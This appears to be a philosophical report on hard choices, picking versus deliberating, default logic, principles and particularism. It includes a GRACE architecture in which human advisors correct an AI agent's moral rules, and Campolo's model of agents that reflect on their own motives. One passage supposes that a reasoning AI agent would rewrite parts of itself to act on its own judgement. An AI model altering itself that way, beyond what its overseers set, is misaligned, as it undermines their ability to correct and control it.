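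The philosopher Ruth Chang describes the options in a hard choice as "on a par". She thinks the agent's existing reasons don't settle the choice, but the agent can still commit to one option, and that commitment gives the agent a new reason. If the student commits himself to his mother, he will give her needs more weight in later decisions. He could decide by tossing a coin instead, but that wouldn't change what he cares about. Wang agrees with Chang that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating, and can come to prefer one option without learning new facts about either.

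Someone who thinks that picking is enough can ask why the student commits to his mother and not to the war. If he has a reason, his reasons had not run out, and if he has none, he has picked a commitment. Chang could reply that committing still differs from picking a can of soup because it shapes how he lives afterwards. That difference is real, but it does not show that anything other than a pick settled which commitment he made, or that picking would have been wrong. On the two-stage view, an option is permissible if the agent prefers nothing to it, and both of the student's options meet that condition.

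Wang accepts picking in some hard choices. It seems entirely appropriate to toss a coin between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings, but for Sartre's student tossing a coin often seems unfitting. Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, suggests a practical explanation for this unease. He would happily toss a coin between almond and cucumber ice cream if he liked them equally, but a tie in a big decision may be a reason to wait. The tie may be only apparent, and waiting may do little harm compared with living with a mistake. This is a good reason for the student not to toss a coin today, though he may still have to decide without a preference if the war leaves him no time.

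Some big decisions may not become clearer with time. Baumann imagines Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child. She expects to be glad of her decision either way, because her preferences will change to fit the life she has. Which life her future self will prefer therefore depends on which one she decides on. Baumann concludes that she may have no reason to go one way rather than the other. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser had also suggested that people may sometimes pick in the most significant decisions of their lives.

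Wang is concerned with artificial agents that work by optimising. One kind combines its objectives into a single weighted score, so it always ranks one option higher or the two exactly equal. Another kind lists every option that no other option beats on all objectives. It would list both Lisbon and Barcelona, but also both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, since the cake does better on one objective. Neither method separates hard choices from the rest. Wang adds that even an agent that could recognise a hard choice would probably have to pick, because it lacks the autonomy to revise its objectives. Language models complicate the argument, since their output can cover several objectives and describe a choice as hard.

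### Brain activity before arbitrary and consequential decisions

In the 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet recorded the electrical activity of people's brains while they moved a hand whenever they liked. A slow build-up of negative voltage over the top of the head, called the readiness potential, began before the moment they said they had decided to move. Libet's volunteers had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so the result applies at most to picking, although many people took it as evidence that the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding.

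In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues compared such arbitrary decisions with ones that had consequences. They recruited 20 people and analysed data from 18, after excluding one for poor recordings and one for very slow responses. Each person first rated 50 non-profit organisations by how much they would like to support them with a $1,000 donation. In each of 360 trials, they then saw two of the organisations and pressed a key with the left or right hand. In the deliberate trials, which made up half of the total, the key decided which organisation might receive $1,000. In the arbitrary trials, each organisation might receive $500 whichever key the person pressed. The money was real, but a lottery determined which of all these decisions would lead to the large donation.

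People treated the two tasks differently, as the researchers had intended. They took 2.33 seconds on average to decide when the decision mattered and 0.99 seconds when it did not. When it mattered, they took longer to choose between organisations they had rated almost equally, and 91% of their decisions matched their earlier ratings. When it did not matter, 52% matched, close to the 50% expected from chance.

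In the last half-second before the key press, the readiness potential was clear in the arbitrary trials but not significantly different from zero in the deliberate ones, and the difference between the two was significant (*p* = 0.003). Of the 18 participants, 14 showed a significant downward slope in voltage over the last second before arbitrary decisions, and 5 did before deliberate ones. Another signal, which reflects preparation to move one particular hand, looked the same in both, so people seem to have prepared the movement itself in much the same way.

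Maoz and colleagues conclude that the readiness potential is most likely absent before deliberate decisions, but the evidence that it is weaker is better than the evidence that it is absent. Their first Bayesian test of whether the potential was present or absent was inconclusive. When they measured the voltage from a later starting point, the data were about three times as probable if the potential was absent as if it was present, which is roughly the threshold for more than inconclusive evidence. A separate test for a slope gave stronger evidence of absence.

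Journal reviewers of an earlier version of the paper by Maoz and colleagues raised this problem and others. One suggested that the sample might be too small to detect a weak readiness potential. Another pointed out that the researchers had filtered out very slow voltage changes, which could have hidden a slow build-up before the longer decisions. A reviewer also noted that people in the arbitrary trials could prepare a response before they saw the organisations.

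The researchers answer some of these points in the published paper. The difference remained but was less clear when they used a filter that kept more of the slow changes (*p* = 0.039). They also compared each person's faster deliberate decisions with their slower arbitrary ones, which cut the gap in time to about a quarter of a second. The two kinds of decision still differed (*p* = 0.004).

To explain the result, Maoz and colleagues used a model in which two running totals, one for each option, race to a threshold. At every step, each total gets a constant push, loses a fraction of its value and changes a little at random. For easy deliberate decisions, the best fit had a push of 0.23 towards the preferred organisation and 0.06 towards the other, with a noise setting of 0.08. For easy arbitrary decisions, the pushes were nearly equal, at 0.24 and 0.21, and the noise setting was 0.22, so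 noise had much more influence on which total won than it did in deliberate decisions. On this account, the readiness potential appears because researchers average recordings from just before a noisy total happened to cross the threshold.

If the model is right, it describes how a brain could break a tie without a reason. But *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* notes that the evidence for such random fluctuations is so far only indirect. In a later experiment, 50 people trying to earn as much money as they could showed a stronger readiness potential before rewarded decisions than before unrewarded, arbitrary ones. This conflicts with the main result, so the readiness potential is not a reliable sign of picking.

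The experiment compares decisions people make with a reason to prefer one option and decisions they make without one. This is different from comparing choosing with deliberation as defined here, because someone who looks at two causes for two seconds and presses the key for the one they like better has a reason for the decision but may not have reflected at all.

### Whether picking is a kind of choosing

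An agent can pick by following a routine, and then it is also choosing. When Ines takes the left-hand can because she always does, she follows a routine, but she has no reason to prefer that can. Her rule is only a reason to stick to some rule or other, since "always take the right-hand can" would have served her just as well.

Picking can also follow deliberation. Ines might deliberate for an evening to narrow her holiday options to two, then toss a coin to pick one.

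A pick belongs to a third class only if no routine produced it. Ines may have a rule she has never noticed, such as reaching for the nearest can, in which case she is choosing. If a random fluctuation in her brain sends her hand to one can, she has neither followed a routine nor reflected, so she has picked without choosing or deliberating. Watching her take one can would not reveal which had happened, but moving the cans around and watching her for a few months might.

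## Giving up an ice cream to keep a promise

On a third Saturday the kiosk's board lists coconut, chocolate and lemon, and if Ines followed her routine she would order chocolate. But only one scoop of chocolate is left, and on Thursday she promised to leave the last one for her friend Farah, who is still parking her car. Ines stops, thinks about it, and orders lemon.

### From noticing to a verdict

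Her thinking went through roughly five steps:

1. She noticed that a principle might bear on the case. The sight of the nearly empty tub reminded her of what she had told Farah.
2. She retrieved candidates. "Keep your promises", "first come, first served" and "don't waste food" came to mind, along with the fact that she likes chocolate better than lemon.
3. She checked whether each one applied. Nobody was going to waste the scoop, because someone would buy it. Being first in the queue gave her no claim on a scoop she had already given up. The promise did apply, since she had said "I'll leave it for you" and not "there will probably be some left".
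4. She settled the conflict between the two considerations that remained, by ranking the promise above her liking for chocolate.
5. She reached a verdict, which was to leave the chocolate.

She still had to order something. With chocolate ruled out, she followed her routine and ordered lemon, so a single order can involve both deliberation and choosing.

At some point she also caught herself thinking that Farah wouldn't really mind, and asked whether she believed this or just wanted the chocolate. This reflective part could come at any step, but it is probably most useful at the third, where wanting the chocolate could easily make the promise seem vaguer than it was.

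Batali (1985), in *A Proposal for Research With the Goal of Formulating A Computational Theory*, planned a computer program that would go through similar steps. Its agent has a stock of imperatives, each pairing a kind of situation with an action, and compares them all with its present situation. If one matches, the agent forms an intention to take that action. If none matches, it gathers more information and tries again. If two match, it starts from a general rule to prefer the more specific one.

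The agent can also overrule that general rule. Suppose it has a special rule to follow imperative 1186 whenever 1186 and 1187 both match, even though 1187 is more specific. Under the general rule it would follow 1187, and under the special rule it would follow 1186, so it has to decide between the two rules. It applies the general rule to this decision, finds that the special rule is more specific, and follows 1186.

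Batali's agent "wires in" most of its actions beforehand and deliberates only when it has no wired-in response or when the response fails. That doesn't explain why Ines stopped, because she had a response ready that would have worked. To stop as she did, the agent would need another wired-in response, such as "stop and think if you have promised this to somebody". Batali accepts that some steps must be wired in, since an agent that had to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on, would never act. The program was far from finished when he described it, so it shows how the steps might fit together but not how well they would work.

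### Horty's logic of defaults

The philosopher John Horty formalises the fourth step in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007). He builds a theory of reasons from default logic, which computer scientists developed for conclusions that hold unless something interferes. A default is a rule of the form *X* → *Y*, read as "*X* counts in favour of *Y*", where *X* is the reason. In ordinary logic, *Y* must be true if *X* is true and implies it, but a default can fail when a better reason counts against *Y*.

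The theory has three parts: a set *W* of facts, a set *D* of defaults, and a priority order <, where *d* < *d*′ means that *d*′ takes priority over *d*. The order may leave some pairs unranked. In Ines's case, let *L* be the fact that she likes chocolate, *P* the fact that she promised the last scoop to Farah, and *T* the statement that she takes it. Then *W* = {*L*, *P*}, and there are two defaults:

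*d*1: *L* → *T*

*d*2: *P* → ¬*T*, with *d*1 < *d*2.

A scenario *S* is a set of defaults that the agent might act on. Writing Prem(*d*) for what stands before a default's arrow, Conc(*d*) for what stands after it, and ⊢ for "logically implies", the theory sorts defaults as follows:

- Triggered(*S*) = {*d* ∈ *D* : *W* ∪ Conc(*S*) ⊢ Prem(*d*)}. The facts and the conclusions already accepted imply the reason.
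- Conflicted(*S*) = {*d* ∈ *D* : *W* ∪ Conc(*S*) ⊢ ¬Conc(*d*)}. They rule out what the default recommends.
- Defeated(*S*) = {*d* ∈ *D* : some *d*′ ∈ Triggered(*S*) has *d* < *d*′ and *W* ∪ {Conc(*d*′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(*d*)}. A triggered default of higher priority recommends something incompatible.

A default is binding if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. The agent should act on a scenario that contains exactly its own binding defaults, which Horty calls a proper scenario. (The full definition also excludes defaults that support each other in a circle, but none do so here.) Two defaults make four possible scenarios:

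| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | *d*1, *d*2 | none | *d*1 | *d*2 | No |
| {*d*1} | *d*1, *d*2 | *d*2 | *d*1 | none | No |
| {*d*2} | *d*1, *d*2 | *d*1 | *d*1 | *d*2 | Yes |
| {*d*1, *d*2} | *d*1, *d*2 | *d*1, *d*2 | *d*1 | none | No |

Only {*d*2} is proper, so Ines should leave the scoop. Her liking for chocolate is still a reason, because *d*1 is triggered, but *d*2 outweighs it.

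Now suppose Farah rings to say that she no longer likes chocolate and Ines can have it. Call this fact *R* and add a third default, *d*3: *R* → Out(*d*2), where Out(*d*2) means that *d*2 no longer counts and so cannot be triggered. Of the eight possible scenarios, only {*d*1, *d*3} is now proper. Farah's release removes *d*2, and nothing else opposes *d*1, so Ines may eat the chocolate.

*The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) uses a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock that helps describe what the release does. A reason is rebutted when a stronger one supports the opposite conclusion, and undercut when something removes it from consideration. In the paper's example of rebuttal, someone on the way to a promised lunch sees a friend drowning in a canal. The promise is still a reason to go to lunch, but the rescue matters more. Farah's call undercuts Ines's promise without strengthening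 her reason for taking the scoop. After the call, Ines owes Farah nothing, whereas if she had instead given the scoop to a child faint with hunger, she would owe Farah at least an explanation.

Nair and Horty think the common philosophical description of deliberation as just weighing reasons is too simple, partly because of undercutting and partly because an agent has to know which options are incompatible before it weighs them. For example, Ines first has to find out whether there is a second tub of chocolate in the freezer, which would let her keep her promise and have chocolate too. She can't assume there is one just because she would like to do both.

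If Ines had promised the last scoop to both Farah and her sister, and neither promise ranked higher, the logic would give two proper scenarios. Ordinary reasoning about obligations leads to absurd conclusions in such cases, even when it uses only two principles that seem safe. The first is that a person who ought to do something ought to do whatever it entails, and the second is that a person who has two compatible obligations ought to fulfil both together. Suppose Ines ought to give Farah the scoop and also ought not to. By the first principle, she ought to give Farah the scoop or throw her into a canal. By the second, she ought to do one of these two things and also not give Farah the scoop, which entails that she ought to throw Farah into a canal.

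Nair and Horty use an example like this to show how hard it is to reason with conflicting obligations. Default logic blocks the argument if Ines draws conclusions within one proper scenario at a time, because none contains both obligations. She can then act on either promise, but the logic gives her no reason to prefer one.

The logic doesn't cover the first three steps, since it starts from a given set of facts and defaults. It also takes the ranking of *d*1 below *d*2 as given, although Horty's paper includes a version in which the agent reasons about the ranking with further defaults. Someone who ranked ice cream above promises could apply the same logic correctly.

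### GRACE, an artificial agent with explicit reasons

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, adapt Horty's logic for artificial agents. They are worried about agents in which a single opaque function settles both what would achieve the goal and what is morally acceptable, because nobody can then inspect or dispute the moral part separately. Their architecture, GRACE, can be wrapped around an existing agent and divides the work among three modules:

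- The Moral Module applies defaults to what the agent observes and works out which types of action are permissible, such as "protect this information".
- The Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, looks for the specific action that best serves its goal within those limits.
- The Guard checks that this action really is of a permitted type, and blocks it if not.

A Moral Advisor, who may be a person or a committee, watches from outside and corrects mistakes. In each correction, the advisor identifies the wrong action, the type of action expected, and the reason for it. The Moral Module can then add that reason to the reasons it already has.

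Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with a therapy assistant that runs on a language model, though they do not recommend using one yet. The assistant starts with two defaults, to protect sensitive data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes, and the second ranks higher. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive, so the privacy default applies, and no other default opposes it. The assistant keeps the location private and takes no other action. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, so the Moral Module adds a default to report such risks and ranks it above privacy.

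In the next case, the patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The defaults about reporting harm and following wishes now conflict, and neither ranks above the other, so the Moral Module permits both actions. The Decision-Making Module has to choose between them, perhaps by estimating how great the risk is and whether an intervention would succeed. If it decides to report the risk by telephone, the Guard may block a call to a number that does not belong to an emergency service.

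In the first case, the assistant failed because it lacked one default, and the advisor could see which one and supply it. This is the design's main attraction. The second case is less reassuring. When no ranking settles a question, the module built to pursue the assistant's goal decides it, even if the question is one of life and death. The advisor could add the missing ranking, but only after somebody noticed it was missing.

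There are two proof-of-concept versions so far, one for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues are still building the full system. They haven't yet tested how much the moral reasoning slows or hampers the agent, how reliably the agent keeps to its constraints in new situations, or how well real overseers can give this kind of advice.

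The Moral Module retrieves and applies reasons, as Ines did, but it follows a fixed procedure and relies on the advisor to find fault with the result. The therapy example has no step like the one where Ines asked whether she was making excuses.

### What principles do for an agent

Ines gave up a scoop of chocolate to keep to her principle, which raises the question of what she gains by having one. The philosopher Robert Nozick took up this question in two lectures at Princeton, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (Nozick, 1991). He starts by observing that principles group actions together so that people treat them alike, and he finds several uses for this grouping.

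One use of principles is to test judgements. Suppose Ines thinks she may take the scoop because Farah is late. She can look for a general principle that would allow it, such as "a promise lapses if the other person is late". But that principle would also let Farah keep £50 she owes Ines if Ines came late to collect it. If Ines can't find a principle that also gives acceptable results in other cases, her judgement may be wrong, or she may have failed to find the right principle. Nozick knows of no mechanical way to tell which. If she does find such a principle, the other cases support her judgement, much as several points on a straight line support the prediction that the next point will lie on it.

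Principles also let other people make plans. Farah can take her time parking if she knows that Ines keeps her promises. Nozick doubts this works if Ines holds the principle only because seeming reliable is useful, since Farah might then wonder whether Ines would keep a promise when breaking it was more useful. A principle may also need to be fairly crude, so that other people can check whether Ines is following it. "Keep your promises unless the circumstances make it inappropriate" might give better results when Ines applies it, but Farah would find it harder to rely on.

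A principle can save Ines effort by removing options before she compares them, as when she crossed off chocolate and went straight to lemon. Nozick adds that she could bring back an excluded option if none of the remaining ones were good enough. Principles may also make her life more coherent, and they let her begin long projects that make sense only if she sticks to them.

The use that interests Nozick most is resisting temptation. He draws on the psychologist George Ainslie, who noticed that people can come to prefer a small reward to a larger, later one as the small one gets close. This can happen when the present value of a future reward falls hyperbolically with delay, for instance *v* = *A*/(1 + *D*), where *A* is its value on arrival and *D* is the delay in days. Suppose the chocolate is worth 5 to Ines when she eats it, and a friendly lunch with Farah on Monday is worth 10 but won't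 happen if Ines breaks her promise.

| Day | Value of Saturday's chocolate | Value of Monday's lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 5/3 = 1.67 | 10/5 = 2.00 |
| Friday | 5/2 = 2.50 | 10/4 = 2.50 |
| Saturday | 5/1 = 5.00 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

Ines meant what she said on Thursday, when she valued the lunch more than the chocolate. On Saturday she would rather have the chocolate. Nozick suggests that Saturday's preference should not decide the matter because it is unrepresentative. She prefers the lunch most of the time beforehand, and afterwards she will wish she had left the chocolate. He treats this as a guide that can have exceptions, not as proof that people should always resist.

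A principle such as "never break a promise to a friend" helps by making one act stand for all the acts of its kind. Suppose Ines faces the same temptation every Saturday. Taking the chocolate today gains her 5 − 3.33 = 1.67. But next Saturday is a week away, so judged from today, she would lose 10/10 − 5/8 = 0.375 by giving in then. The loss is smaller for each later Saturday, but the losses over the next thirteen Saturdays add up to about 1.68, slightly more than today's gain. If today's decision stands for at least those thirteen as well, she will leave the chocolate.

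But breaking one promise doesn't commit her to breaking the next thirteen. Nozick agrees, and says it would be instructive to work out how people manage to connect the acts. His answer is that if this Saturday is like all the others, giving in now is evidence that she will give in again. It may also make that more likely, because she will have less faith in the principle and may put less effort into keeping it. This is plausible for somebody trying to give up smoking, but less so for somebody who breaks one promise, feels awful and is more careful afterwards.

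Nozick doesn't distinguish between principles and rules in this discussion, and his examples, such as "never eat snacks between meals", are close to routines in the sense used here. A rule like that may work best when the person doesn't reconsider it at the moment of temptation, when deliberation is most likely to produce an excuse.

### Deliberating without asking what one ought to do

Ines asked herself what she ought to do. In *Practical Deliberation is Normative*, Hambly defends the view that nobody can deliberate about what to do without using normative concepts, such as *ought* or *reason*. In its strong form, the view is that deliberating about whether to take the scoop is the same thing as deliberating about whether one ought to take it. A weaker form, which Hambly calls the Reasons Claim, is only that nobody can deliberate without thinking of and weighing what they take to be reasons.

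The philosopher Derek Baker objects that deliberation often begins with "What do I want to do now?" Hambly replies that people cannot deliberate by asking just any question. Someone deciding between law school and a job in philosophy can't decide by asking what Napoleon would do in their place, because they don't think the answer is relevant. Hambly argues that if they do treat their own desires as relevant, they are treating them as reasons.

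Matthew Silverstein, another critic, thinks a person can weigh considerations about where to have lunch without using any normative concept. Hambly suggests making two lists, one of everything that bears on where to eat and the other of everything that bears on where you *ought* to eat. The lists will be the same. Hambly admits that this leaves a gap, since people could weigh the same items differently for each question, but finds it mysterious why they would.

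A harder case is a sceptic who thinks no norm has any real authority. Stan Husi holds that such a person can still deliberate by following norms to which they are committed, as if steering by a map. Hambly answers that if the commitment is only a desire to follow the norm, the sceptic still has to consider whether that desire is a reason to act. That is a fair question, but a sceptic might never ask it, and someone who carefully compares options by the standards they happen to have still seems to be deliberating.

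The weaker claim is easier to accept, largely because of how deliberation is defined. Anyone who defines it as retrieving reasons and applying them, as this report does, has already accepted something close to the Reasons Claim. The strong claim faces a further problem, which Hambly considers the most promising objection for critics. Ines could conclude that she ought to leave the chocolate and then order it anyway. She could also decide between identical cans of soup without thinking that she ought to take either. So a judgement about what one ought to do is neither necessary nor sufficient for a decision, which is odd if deliberation ends in such a judgement and its purpose is to produce a decision. Hambly partly answers this by suggesting that rationality may require people to intend what they believe they ought to do, in which case Ines would be irrational if she ordered the chocolate.

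### Doing without principles

Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of particularism, the view that good moral judgement does not depend on general principles. He argues from holism about reasons, the view that what favours an action in one situation may count for nothing in another, or count against it. Ines's promise, for example, stops being a reason to leave the scoop once Farah releases her from it. A particularist may say that if reasons can change like this, no set of principles will capture them.

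Horty applies his logic to this argument in *Reasons as Defaults*, and the ice cream case shows where the argument is weak. The promise stops being a reason when Farah rings, but the three defaults that explain why are general and do not change, so holism is compatible with principles. A particularist could reply that the exceptions never end. A promise may lapse because somebody extracted it by threats, and a release may not count if Farah gave it only because Ines was sulking. This is a reason to doubt that anyone could write a complete list of defaults, but an incomplete list may still be good enough in most cases.

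One objection to particularism is that if anything can be a reason in the right context, there seems to be no deep difference between pain and shoelace colour. Some particularists answer that pain is a "default reason", which counts unless something stops it, whereas shoelace colour counts only in special circumstances. *Turning on default reasons* (2007) argues that most ways of drawing this distinction are either implausible or too weak to help. In *Particularism and Default Reasons* (2004), Vayrynen considers a version in which default reasons depend on what is normal. How widely such a reason holds then depends on how the world happens to be, so Vayrynen concludes that default reasons cannot support particularism over its rivals.

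An agent can also care about reasons without caring whether they are general. On this approach, Ines needs a reason that makes leaving the scoop worth doing, and "Farah is counting on it" is enough whether or not it falls under a general principle. This approach also conflicts with Nozick's way of testing judgements, in which verdicts about some cases support a principle, which in turn supports a verdict about another case. When Ines judges that she should leave the scoop, she judges only that the reasons for leaving it are decisive. Her confidence in that verdict can prompt her to look for reasons, which she then has to assess on their own merits, but it is not itself a further reason.

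A defender of Nozick's method could point out that a strong verdict is sometimes a response to a good reason that Ines can't yet put into words. But once she has thought about the case for some time and found no such reason, her verdict deserves extra weight only if her similar verdicts have usually turned out to have good reasons behind them, and most people don't keep track of that.

Particularists and others who do without principles can still deliberate, because the definition used here requires principles *or* reasons. But they lose some of the help that Nozick describes. Farah would have to rely on Ines's good judgement about each new case, which is harder to predict than what a principle would require but may be enough between friends.

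### Harman on the principles people cite

If Farah asked why there was chocolate left for her, Ines would probably mention the promise. The philosopher Gilbert Harman doubted that such answers describe the reasoning that produced the decision. *Notes on Practical Reasoning* (Harman, 2011) separates external reasoning, which people do with others by arguing and explaining, from internal reasoning, by which they change their own beliefs and plans. He thought internal reasoning was mostly unconscious, and that people were aware of at most some of its results. A person who seems to hear herself reason may only be imagining a conversation.

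Harman thinks people probably reason internally by adjusting many beliefs, goals and plans to one another at the same time until they fit together, rather than step by step. His evidence comes partly from experiments with simulated trials. People first gave their opinions on general matters, such as how far to trust a certain kind of eyewitness identification, and then judged a difficult case that depended on them. They disagreed about the verdict, but people on both sides ended up very confident, and their views on the general matters had shifted to fit their verdict. Telling people to consider how the case would have looked if the evidence had come in a different order reduced these effects but did not remove them.

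This is a problem for Ines's fourth step. In Horty's logic, the ranking of promises above ice cream is fixed, and the verdict follows from it. If people are like the simulated jurors, the ranking may also change to suit the verdict. If Ines were leaning towards the chocolate, she might come to feel that a promise about ice cream hardly counts as a promise, and then be quite sure she had done nothing wrong.

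Harman also thinks it odd that debates over particularism assume people can state their moral principles. Linguists explain how people speak by rules that most speakers have never heard of, and moral judgement might work similarly. Ines might then have a principle about promises that she can't state, and "keep your promises" would be only a rough description of it. This weakens the case for particularism, because people who can't state a principle may still be following one.

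The comparison with grammar is only an analogy, and the experiments Harman describes concerned verdicts in hard cases, not promises about ice cream. They do show that people can change their general opinions to fit a conclusion. Other experiments on how people explain their choices suggest that they sometimes make up their reasons afterwards. But a principle can affect what people do even if they didn't use it to reach their initial decision. If Ines is about to order the chocolate and imagines explaining this to Farah, she may find that she can't justify it, and order lemon.

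## An agent moved by hunger and thirst that begins to reflect

Ines still wanted the last scoop of chocolate when she gave it up. She also wanted her promise, rather than her taste for chocolate, to settle the order. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such wants about one's own motives central to his account of persons in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971).

A first-order desire, in Frankfurt's terms, is a desire to do something or not to do it, such as Ines's desire to eat the scoop. A person's will is the first-order desire that actually gets them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some other desire, and a person can have one without wanting to act on that other desire. *Frankfurt's Theory* gives his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts. She might want to crave the drug, to understand the craving better, without wanting to take it. A second-order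 volition goes further. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines it as wanting something to be one's will. Ines had one at the kiosk, because she wanted her desire to keep the promise to be the one she acted on.

Frankfurt calls an agent without second-order volitions a wanton. Its desires move it, but it doesn't care which of them does. He put very young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires in this class, and adults can belong to it too. Suppose two addicts both crave a drug and also want to stay off it. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, and feels defeated when he takes the drug. The wanton addict has no preference about which desire he acts on.

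Frankfurt allows that a wanton may reason, and even deliberate, about how to get what it wants. If the wanton addict compares three dealers, recalls that one cheated him, and wonders whether his memory is reliable, he deliberates by the definition used here. So the distinction between wantons and persons differs from the distinction between choosing and deliberating. Second-order volitions also don't make an agent good, since a surgeon might want to be moved by ambition and not by pity.

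### Adding up the forces

If people start life as wantons, something must turn most of them into agents who care about their motives. Michele Campolo, an independent researcher who works on how to build AI systems that act well, has proposed a model of how this could happen. In this model, several forces, such as reflexes, habits and emotions, act on the agent at once. Each force is a vector of numbers that give the strength of its push towards each available action. The agent adds the vectors and takes the action with the largest total.

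One of the forces is what seems worth doing to the agent, and reasoning can change it. This reasoning needs no language. Campolo's example is a mammal in a maze with food at the exit, which uses smell and its memory of the branches it has tried to judge where to go next. Suppose it is very hungry, slightly thirsty, and has just come across some water. With invented numbers, the forces might be:

| Force | Go on for food | Turn back | Drink |
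|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Thirst | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| What seems worth doing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The mammal continues toward the food. But if it works out that it may not find water again for some time, the last force might rise from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 4). The sum is then (5, 1, 7), and it stops to drink although its hunger is stronger than its thirst. In both cases it adds up the forces and acts on the largest total without examining its motives, so it chooses but does not deliberate.

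Campolo is interested in agents that can be moved by general reasoning. He uses the term for reasoning that an agent learns because it helps with many tasks, and that the agent can extend to new situations and eventually to abstract topics, including reasoning itself. He says such reasoning is the main cause of an action if the agent would have acted differently without it, and if the same is not true of any other force.

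The mammal's thoughts about water are hardly general, but its case shows how demanding this test is. If either the reasoning or the thirst were removed, the sum would be (5, 1, 4) and the mammal would go on for food. The reasoning therefore made a difference, but only together with the thirst, so the mammal fails the test. It would pass if reasoning had raised the last force to (0, 0, 6), for a sum of (5, 1, 9), because it would then drink even without its thirst.

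The test can also miss the influence of reasoning when appetite pushes the same way. If thirst and the last force both push towards drinking with a strength of 6, the mammal would still drink if either one were removed, so neither counts as the main cause. An agent whose appetites usually agree with its judgement would rarely pass, however much it reasoned. This is a limited problem because Campolo requires the agent to pass only in some situations, and not necessarily from the start. A young child qualifies if the child will later be able to reason this way.

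### From the maze to a question about motives

Campolo's main claim is that a wanton of this kind, once it has learned and reasoned enough, becomes a moral agent. His support for the steps varies a good deal:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent learns reasoning that works on many subjects, including itself. | Assumed, as part of the kind of agent he considers |
| 2. It notices that several forces move it, and that it would sometimes act differently if it reasoned differently. | Expected |
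| 3. It asks whether acting on what seems worth doing is itself worth doing. | Argued |
| 4. It answers with methods it learned on other problems. | Argued |
| 5. It concludes that reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing are among the things most worth doing. | Assumed |
| 6. It prefers to act on reliable ways of finding out what is worth doing. | Expected |
| 7. It judges that general reasoning is one of those ways. | Partly argued, partly intuition |
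| 8. It now cares which force moves it, so it is no longer a wanton. | Follows from 6 and 7 |
| 9. It acts morally, in a minimal sense. | Follows from 5 and 8, if the preferred force wins |

The argument for step 3 is that some aimless exploration helps in many tasks, because an agent that never tried out odd questions would miss new solutions. An agent with this habit will eventually ask odd questions about itself. Step 4 also assumes that a skill learned for one purpose can transfer to another. An animal that has learned to judge how far it is from water may come to judge how far it is from answering a question. It may also have learned to notice when it is uncertain and to think longer when that helps.

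Campolo describes two ways an agent could reach step 6. In the first, the agent compares different ways of deciding what to do. If some are more reliable than others, they seem more worth following, and if none is, the comparison doesn't matter. Hunger then seems an unreliable way to decide, since it leads to the right action when the body needs food but to the wrong one in many other cases. The second way starts from step 5. An agent that thinks suffering is bad may wonder whether it is bad in itself, whoever suffers, and will then want a reliable way to find out what else is good or bad in itself. Campolo claims only that rejecting step 6 would seem less sensible to the agent, not that the agent would contradict itself by doing so.

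The weak point is the word "reliable". The mammal can test its sense of smell by checking whether following it leads to food, but it has no comparable way to test whether suffering matters more than, say, keeping the corridors tidy. If there is no fact about what matters, no method of finding out can be reliable. Campolo allows for this by adding "if there are any" when he mentions reliable methods, but an agent with no reliable methods would have endorsed nothing in particular.

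At step 7, he argues that the agent's reasoning is reliable partly because it has already led the agent to care about suffering. This reason will persuade only people who already accept step 5. Without step 5, the first route might still produce an agent that endorses its own reasoning and so stops being a wanton, but that agent's reasoning could lead it to almost any goal.

Endorsing a force doesn't make it stronger, either. Suppose the mammal could reflect and concluded that it ought to drink, with the last force at (0, 0, 4). If its hunger then rose so that it pushed for food with a strength of 8, the sum would be (8, 1, 7), and the mammal would go for food against its judgement, like the unwilling addict. Campolo expects that an agent able to alter itself will fix this over time, because becoming more likely to do what matters will seem worth doing. That is plausible for software that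 can rewrite parts of itself, but people have to use cruder methods, such as keeping no cigarettes in the house.

The account has so many steps that at least one could easily be wrong. Campolo replies that it only has to be roughly right, because an agent might reach the same conclusions by other steps. He adds that it describes some people quite well. Everyone starts out as a baby driven by various urges, and a few people, especially moral philosophers, end up spending years on what is worth doing and let the answer shape their lives. This shows that an agent can develop this way, but not that most reasoning agents would, since other people reflect at length and stay selfish.

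### Whether reasoning leads to the same goals

Step 5 needs the most defence. Campolo has argued for it separately, partly with a thought experiment. Suppose Ines will suffer badly tomorrow unless she presses a button. She is in no pain now and feels no dread, so if she presses it, it is because she has worked out that pressing it is better. Now suppose a stranger will suffer instead, and Ines will feel no pity or guilt whatever she does. Campolo hopes that most readers would press the button in both cases. He takes this as a sign that suffering seems important to a reasoning agent regardless of who suffers, and that a mind without human emotions could reason the same way.

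But everyone who answers has grown up with pity and guilt. Asking people to ignore these feelings for a minute doesn't remove what they learned from having them, so their answers are weak evidence about an agent that never had such feelings.

The most direct challenge is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (2012), which holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. The usual example is a machine that plans brilliantly and wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Learning all about suffering would make it better at predicting what people do, and it might use that knowledge to get more wire from them.

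Campolo can accept that someone could build this machine. His claim covers only agents that can question any of their goals and whose conclusions can affect what they do on any subject. A machine whose reasoning influences its actions only when that helps make paperclips isn't such an agent. Bostrom's thesis and Campolo's claim could both be true, because the first is about which agents are possible and the second is about what one kind of agent would do.

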